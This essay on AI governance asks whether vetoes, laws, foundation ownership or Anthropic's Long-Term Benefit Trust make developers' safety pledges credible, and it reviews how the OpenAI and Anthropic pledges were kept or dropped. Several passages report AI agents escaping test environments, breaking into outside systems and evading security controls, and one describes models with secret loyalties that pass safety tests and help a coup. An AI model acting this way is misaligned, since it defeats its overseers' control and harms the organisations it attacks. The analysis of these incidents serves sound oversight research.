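The statement gives weaker support to the view that only law binds than its list of names suggests. It says that a private pledge gave way and accuses Anthropic of bending regulation to suit itself, but it doesn't propose a law to replace the pledge. This omission probably helped Soares and Verdon to sign the same text. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks himself said the coalition's members disagree on almost everything. Hart's signature also doesn't show that he has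 given up on private checks. He and Zingales had recommended several to founders who want to prevent drift, including charter provisions, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations.

### Where law has the same weaknesses

Legislators cannot foresee every case either. Hart and Zingales doubt that regulation can make companies bear the cost of every harm they cause, which is one reason they want companies to consider more than profit. But a legislature can move the residual right by letting a regulator decide cases that the statute does not mention. When it instead requires a developer to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote, as California's law does, it leaves much of that right with the developer.

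Companies also influence the laws that are supposed to restrain them. California's safety law lost some of its force after technology companies lobbied against it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had turned its existing policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that lawmakers treat a bill a company circulates as the company's request.

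The Trump administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) rejected the charge and judged that the company's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. Even if Albergotti is right, a sincere company may write rules that happen to fit what it already does.

A regulator also needs to know what happens inside the company, and it learns much of this from the company or its staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to the California law reduced the range of employees it protects when they report a danger. In the earlier example of internal deployment, even a regulator with full legal powers could not act if nobody told it that the copies were running.

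Private checks already depend on law. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, points out that Elon Musk relied on the law of charitable purpose, directors' duties and corporate control when he sued Sam Altman over OpenAI's direction. A judge can enforce what a company's founders choose to put in its charter.

### Companies that foundations own

Private checks do not always give way. Some charitable foundations have controlled large companies for more than a century. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still holds most of the votes in the Carlsberg brewing group. Foundation-controlled companies are common in Denmark and include the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A Danish foundation has no owners, and its founder gives up the shares for good. As long as the foundation keeps its majority of the votes, no bidder can buy control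 without its agreement, which prevents amoral drift through a takeover it opposes.

Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange did no worse financially than other listed companies. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen later followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. Well-run companies may be more likely to choose separate boards, so the study cannot show that separation caused the difference.

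These findings are good evidence that a body without owners can keep control of a company and run it competently. They are weaker evidence about safety pledges, because they measure profit, and a foundation that votes as any sensible investor would has no promise to keep at the expense of profit. Founders also tend to leave already successful companies to foundations. None of the 113 companies had to decide whether to withhold its most valuable product from the market while a rival prepared to sell something similar.

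Carlsberg's foundation has also loosened its own rules. In 2007 it changed its charter so that it could own less than half of the company's shares, provided it kept a majority of the votes. This gave Carlsberg more room to raise money by issuing new shares. The foundation decides how to vote its shares, but a Danish foundation cannot make such a change to its charter without approval from the public authorities that supervise foundations.

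## The case against dividing control

People who want vetoes or laws worry about a developer that decides alone, while opponents of dividing control worry more about the people who would join the decision. Their four arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Stewardship

Anthropic's seven founders argue that people who believe in a mission protect it better than outsiders do. In the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, they call themselves "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Through a separate company, they cast 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a trust elects most of the board.

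Their argument assumes that the founders care more about the mission than anyone who might replace them, and that investor pressure is the main threat to the mission. The prospectus offers some evidence of the founders' commitment. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and chose not to build image and video generators to save compute for research and safety. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that their votes also make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder. This protects against the takeovers that Hart and Zingales feared.

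Some laboratory research suggests that supervision can weaken good intentions. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one player decide how much to give up for the benefit of another, who could first set a minimum. Most people gave less when the other player set one. A developer's staff might similarly do only what an outside panel requires.

The evidence from the prospectus is weaker than it looks. Skipping image generators saved scarce compute, so it may also have been good business. The charity pledge reduces what founders personally gain from a high share price, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each still owned about 3.2 percent of the ordinary shares after the sale. The fifth of that stake that a founder would keep is worth billions of dollars, and she may still want her charities to receive as much as possible from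 the rest.

The best reply is that outsiders cannot tell good stewards from bad ones in advance, since insincere founders would write much the same prospectus. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that shareholders must simply trust the founders to do the right thing. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Sincere founders also make mistakes, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can direct the controlling vote.

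Defenders of stewardship can answer that outside guardians have also done badly. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that OpenAI's former directors damaged safety by trying to protect it, because Sam Altman kept his job while the directors and leading researchers who worried most about safety left. That is a good reason to choose guardians carefully, but it gives the public no new reason to trust founders. Amodei himself has asked for regulators who could block his company's releases.

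### Responsibility and speed

In *Federalist No. 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton opposed putting several people in charge of the executive branch. He argued that a single person acts faster, and that having several "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" because each can blame the others. Applied to AI, the argument assumes that people do less when others share a duty, and that a dangerous model may require action before several people can meet.

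Psychologists have tested the first assumption. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané asked university students, each alone in a room, to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a person who seemed to have a seizure and asked for help.

| Who the student thought could hear the seizure | Students who sought help before it ended | Average time to respond |
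|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other person | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four other people | 31% | 166 seconds |

Something similar can happen among trained professionals. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. A radar plane with a crew of 19 was in the area to help prevent such mistakes. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook found that controllers on the plane had divided their duties in a way that left nobody clearly responsible for the helicopters. Only one officer faced a court martial, and he was acquitted.

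These findings are less damaging to shared control than they seem. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of helping, and act independently, the chance that at least one helps is about 84 percent. That is almost the same as for the lone student, so the extra bystanders made little difference to whether anyone helped. Outside the laboratory, extra bystanders may make help more likely. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that somebody intervened in about nine out of ten, and that intervention was more likely when more people were present.

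How quickly parties who share control can shut down a model depends on whether all of them must agree. In an invented example, a model starts copying itself to outside computers at night, and each of three parties has an 80 percent chance of responding within an hour. If all three must agree to shut the model down, they will do so within the hour only 51 percent of the time. If any one of them can do it, the figure is 99 percent. But letting any one party act also leads to more false alarms. If each party wrongly stops the model in 2 percent of weeks, false alarms will stop it in about 6 percent of weeks.

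A developer can therefore let one person stop a system and require several to restart it. Releases are less urgent, because a developer usually plans them months ahead. Hamilton confined his argument to the executive and thought slow deliberation was often useful in a legislature. To keep responsibility clear, the developer could name one person to answer for each decision and publish how every veto holder voted.

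### Safety rules as a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell or to keep rivals out. An agreement between AI developers to delay powerful models might reduce danger, but it would also protect each of them from being overtaken.

This concern became prominent in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His plan included an antitrust waiver so that developers in democratic countries could agree on limits, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company, called the idea "a cartel by any other name". He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant companies both writing them and deciding how fast the technology advances.

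Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez leaves out that the regulator had recognised a few others, which disappeared through mergers. His point about evaluators who depend on the companies they grade still holds.

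Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, raised the related objection that companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. As a hypothetical example of such a barrier, a testing requirement that costs $20 million would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion, but 20 percent for one earning $100 million.

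US law already treats such agreements with suspicion. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering the reasons for them. Safety may not be an excuse even where courts do consider reasons. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding on the ground that it endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead compares several ways to organise a pause, based on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

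| Form of pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test can still hold back another's product |
| Developers sign a formal agreement with each other | High, because they promise each other to supply less |

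The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. Verification and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more credible, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the agreement exists.

Some antitrust experts think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation against catastrophic risks. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for an antitrust waiver for his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google. But agreeing to withhold products goes much further than talking about safety, so his view doesn't settle whether a joint pause would be lawful.

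Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei has also written that regulation covering all US frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes that passage while attacking his plan. A statute would remove the need for an illegal agreement but only partly answer Ferguson's objection, because large companies can shape a statute to burden small ones. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers until they reached the frontier.

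Opening the rule-making to more participants would also help. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary standards as a "second-best" form of governance, provided that many kinds of participant develop them in an open process. When AI companies proposed a common standards framework to the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it with government and civil society involved. Gomez wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). He runs a smaller competitor and has an interest in the outcome. His complaint is still a sound reason to keep a developer's rivals from holding the veto, but it doesn't count against giving one to somebody else.

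### More places to steal from

The security argument concerns model weights, which a developer cannot reliably recover once a thief has copied them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access.

Suppose that each custodian has a 3 percent chance of losing its copy to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the annual risk that at least one copy is stolen is 8.7 percent with three custodians and 14.1 percent with five. In practice, thieves would look for the weakest one, so a single careless custodian could matter more than the number of custodians.

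The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites may make the sites less secure, because any new guard could be an insider who helps a thief, and guards may relax when they expect others to be watching.

This is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, which would be a poor way to restrain a developer anyway. It is much weaker against other checks. A trustee who elects directors doesn't need the weights, and neither does a regulator who must approve a release. Evaluators can test a model on the developer's own machines, although giving an evaluator the same access as an employee adds another person a spy could bribe. Engineers have proposed ways to split weights so that no single custodian has a usable copy.

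### When a few people control everything

Keeping weights in one place and letting a few people make the decisions creates its own danger. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that concern for safety is letting a few companies control who may do frontier research and what researchers may study. The most detailed account of where this could lead is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought.

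Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more capable than humans could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
- A developer's executives could train models with secret loyalties, which pass safety tests and later serve the people who planted them. A military that bought such models might not find out until a coup began.
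- A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking to overpower everyone else.

They recommend that developers make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

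Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI systems becoming far more capable and widely trusted. Still, it exposes a weakness in the stewardship argument. The founders' good intentions offer less protection if one executive can secretly change what a model is loyal to, and employees who would object have less influence once models do their jobs.

The argument also complicates the case for law, because a government with sole control over advanced AI could abuse it as easily as a company could. A licensing system that left only one developer in business would increase the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want checks on officials as well as executives.

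A developer can let a legislature or a rival's safety team use a model without giving them its weights, so sharing powerful systems conflicts less with good security than it seems to. An audit for secret loyalties needs deeper access and would bring more outsiders into the developer's offices. For founders who have no plans to seize power, the added security risk and some delay are the main drawbacks.

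## How pledges fare when the developer alone controls them

Whether divided control makes safety pledges more credible depends partly on how well developers keep them without it. The most systematic evidence comes from pledges that were mostly easy to keep.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights of unreleased models, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The White House set up no way to check whether they kept these promises. Their record still matters because AI companies signed another voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026.

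In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

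The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 92.2% |
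| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by simulating attacks and misuse | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Protect model weights | 22.9% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 83.9 percent. The bottom score is uncertain because the paper gives Palantir full marks in the detailed results but a zero in the text, which explains the different figure of 17 percent in the abstract. On either figure, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned them a point for protecting model weights.

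These scores measure public disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details from thieves. A company can also earn a point while doing something that works against the promise. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

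The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behavior. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but they might have done so anyway because it advertises the models. None of the eight commitments required a company to withhold a model that it wanted to release, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when keeping a promise goes against a company's interests. Two other pledges provide better evidence.

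### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Few safety pledges contain a number, and a researcher deciding whether to join the team could reasonably have relied on this one.

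Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent.

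One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 400 two years later, a fifth of the original amount would be 20 units, or only 5 percent of the later total.

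The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim it has time to provide the compute, but the team that was supposed to use it no longer exists. OpenAI could abandon the promise without announcing it, because its managers could refuse one request for chips after another and each refusal could pass for an ordinary budget decision. A veto would not have helped, because a veto can only block actions and this was a promise to act.

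### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's best-known pledge was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The pledge appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at higher levels needed stronger security and stricter limits on their use. The company's board could change the policy after consulting Anthropic's trust.

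The policy influenced what Anthropic released and how. In May 2025, the company applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had sound technical reasons for the change, but outsiders cannot rely much on a standard that a company can change just before having to meet it.

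Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further by dropping the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now "cannot make guarantees" that it will meet the standard it recommends to the industry. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was the conduct of its rivals. In 2023 it had hoped that its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, but few had. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among actions he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated concern for safety. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of the exchange.

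Calvin also objected to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's safety law. He said it was weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the stricter document is the one Anthropic can rewrite at will.

Anthropic had always said it could revise the policy, and it announced the February change openly, so calling the change a broken promise would be too simple. But it dropped its promise to pause because rivals were pressing ahead. Outsiders most need such a promise in that situation, because a developer with no serious competition gives up little by waiting.

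### Pauses that developers chose in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down at their own expense several times in 2026, although the record so far suggested that a developer would never do so.

| Decision | What the developer gave up | Did an earlier pledge require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks of one stage of training, and a longer wait for its largest planned run | Partly |
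| OpenAI pauses more work (September) | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The planned release of a new model | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Apparently not |
| Anthropic adds a waiting period (November) | 14 days' help from each new frontier model in building better ones | Apparently not |

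OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents left a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. He wanted the whole field to agree on safety standards but said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

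OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, and on 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be at that level for cybersecurity. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to hold back work on Astra until its safeguards were good enough. But it did not prescribe a two-week pause, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

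According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause brought significant costs and research delays from tighter security, and new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Staff must now pause activity that looks like a serious breach unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

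But outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI assesses its own models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) cites a recent Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety. Whichever account is right, OpenAI can reorganise the people who decide whether its pledge applies.

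The September pause came after an internal model got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September and reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. Both decisions responded to models acting without authorisation. The framework's thresholds concern what models can do, but its safeguards also cover some risks from models that misbehave, so it is debatable whether the framework required OpenAI to stop.

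Anthropic's delay is less closely tied to any earlier pledge. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore set the standard at about the same time it found that it fell short. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

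Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one during testing, while smaller research projects continued.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment and security research during that time. The wait is meant to let them examine the model before they use it to build its successor. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

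Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress supports him. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR found the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks means losing about as much progress as losing twelve would have meant the year before. Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, since it can keep improving its existing models.

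Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors were not worried about the delay.

### Whether anyone can check a pause

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pre-training and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

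Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October, in its filing for the share sale, that it had delayed pre-training for more than a month. Tech Trenches, though hostile to the company, accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement to investors in a prospectus carries legal risk. But securities law doesn't require Anthropic to wait until January or to finish its security work first.

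The public record probably also makes developers look more cautious than they are, because companies have good reason to announce a pause but usually say nothing when they consider one and decide against it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often developers slow down when they should.

### Why the pauses happened

Differences in how much companies had to give up explain part of the pattern. Publishing a report on a model's abilities requires little sacrifice, and nearly every company did it. Giving up a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have taken scarce chips away from its products for years, whereas a two-week pause ends before it does lasting damage. But some of the restraint did require a larger sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic had models in the Mythos class in February 2026 and did not release them generally until June. He thinks the delay probably lost the company much of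 its several-month lead.

A pause can also be less of a sacrifice than it appears. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When chips are that scarce, a developer that suspends training may be able to use some of them for paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

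Visibility probably matters too. Outsiders could not see how many chips the superalignment team received, and they still cannot inspect how most companies protect their weights. By contrast, Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly ignore it. However, Anthropic publicly gave up its promise to pause and defended the decision, so visibility does not guarantee that a company will keep its pledge.

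Recent incidents best explain OpenAI's behavior. It paused in August and September, both times after its models had escaped their restrictions. Anthropic had revealed similar break-ins by its own models in July, and more than 1,000 technology workers then petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. In the earlier example, a developer would lose 10 by holding back a model and 4 by breaking its word. A public break-in adds lawsuits, lost customers and angry staff to the losses from carrying on. If these raise the 4 to 12, the developer will pause whether or not it ever promised to.

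This kind of restraint comes after something has gone wrong, and it may fade as people forget the incident. Anthropic's delay is partial evidence that restraint doesn't always need an incident, because Amodei says none caused it. But he made the decision only a few months after his company's own models had broken into three organisations.

Rivals' conduct had the clearest influence on Anthropic. It dropped its promise to pause because competitors had not made the same one, and it delayed training in November after OpenAI had also lost time. Comparing its 14-day rule with the law Amodei wants gives a rough measure of how much rivals matter. The law would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build better ones, while Anthropic is willing to wait only 14 days by itself.

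OpenAI similarly complains that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But OpenAI paused in August without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so competition does not always prevent a developer from acting alone.

Only one decision in the table, the August pause, had a clear basis in an earlier written pledge. In the other cases, the leaders seem to have acted mainly on their own judgement of the danger, and the news would have been a better guide to their decisions than the companies' policies. Relying on their judgement is creditable if it is good, but it does little to help outsiders predict what the same leaders will do next year.

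Both companies have since made new promises of the same kind. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Neither statement gives outsiders a test for when the company must act. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong. Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

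## Who can remove the check: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned an outside check on itself in 2021, two years before it published its scaling policy. Its early investment documents provided for a committee that would eventually choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic and its lawyers then looked for weaknesses in the plan, and in 2023 a revised version became the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is probably the fullest attempt by a frontier developer to give outsiders lasting power over the company.

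Anthropic explained its reasons that year. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the company often pays directors in shares. These arrangements push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over terms, but people whom a dangerous AI model might hurt usually have no contract with its developer. Anthropic thought that AI might affect such people on an unprecedented scale and that the law had not yet adapted.

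Anthropic's directors could already weigh the public's interests against profit because the company is a public benefit corporation. But being allowed to favour the public gives directors little reason to do so when it is expensive. Anthropic created the trust to give them a reason, by letting people with no financial stake in the company appoint and remove most of the board.

### Choosing directors instead of vetoing models

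Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve a stated aim rather than to look after money or property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its aim, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust has places for five trustees and holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors.

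The trust's power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the original plan, which they helped to design as the company's outside lawyers. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board confirmed that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. Anthropic later enlarged the board, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus.

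The trust can appoint directors but cannot veto the company's decisions. If the trustees decide that a new model is too dangerous to release, they cannot order Anthropic to hold it back. They cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can try to persuade the directors, and if that fails, they can remove some of them and elect people who seem more likely to vote for a delay. The new directors must then study the case and decide for themselves, because they owe duties to the company and its stockholders and don't take orders from the trust. If the other three directors favour release, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it to block it, and Anthropic may have already released the model by then.

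The trust's majority is also weakened by an additional approval requirement that Zinner notes on one of its four seats. The trust can fill only three seats by itself, and the general stockholder vote fills another three, so the seventh director can break a tie. Anyone who can refuse the trust's candidates for that seat can push the trust towards a compromise candidate, who may be the director least willing to stop a valuable release.

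Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would deal mainly with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It never expected them to rule on particular products. The power to appoint directors suits that job reasonably well, because directors who know that the trustees will judge them on safety may be more careful from the start, so that nobody needs to intervene in a release at the last minute.

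The trustees still need to know what the company is doing. According to Morley and colleagues, they can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trust before certain major actions. For example, the certificate requires five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes, which is a short time for part-time overseers. When the trust began, its five members included the heads of the research organisation RAND, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the charity Evidence Action.

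### Why the designers left a way out

The designers wanted the trust to be hard to undo but doubted that they had got it right on the first try. Anthropic called it an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it out as an example for others. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust or its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree. This route closes once the trust can elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would then be negotiating with directors they had chosen.
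- A large enough supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, whether or not the trustees consent.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe". The required supermajority would rise over time because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment as it gained experience, and expected its technology to become more dangerous.

There is a good argument for some kind of failsafe. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, but the trustees choose their own successors and the public cannot vote them out. Without a failsafe, the company would have no remedy if they became careless or started to pursue a private cause. The trust's creators had reason to worry about this, since the guardians at Ben & Jerry's allegedly harmed both that company's investors and its mission.

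However, stockholders can also use a failsafe meant for bad trustees against good ones. If the trustees elect directors who delay a model for a year, and the company loses a large part of its value as a result, stockholders will probably think the trustees are behaving badly, just when the trustees are most needed to protect a safety pledge.

The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* centred its criticism on stockholders' apparent power to overrule, change or abolish the trust. The details of that power were unpublished, and the post argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post didn't prove that the trust was powerless, but it was right to call for evidence that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

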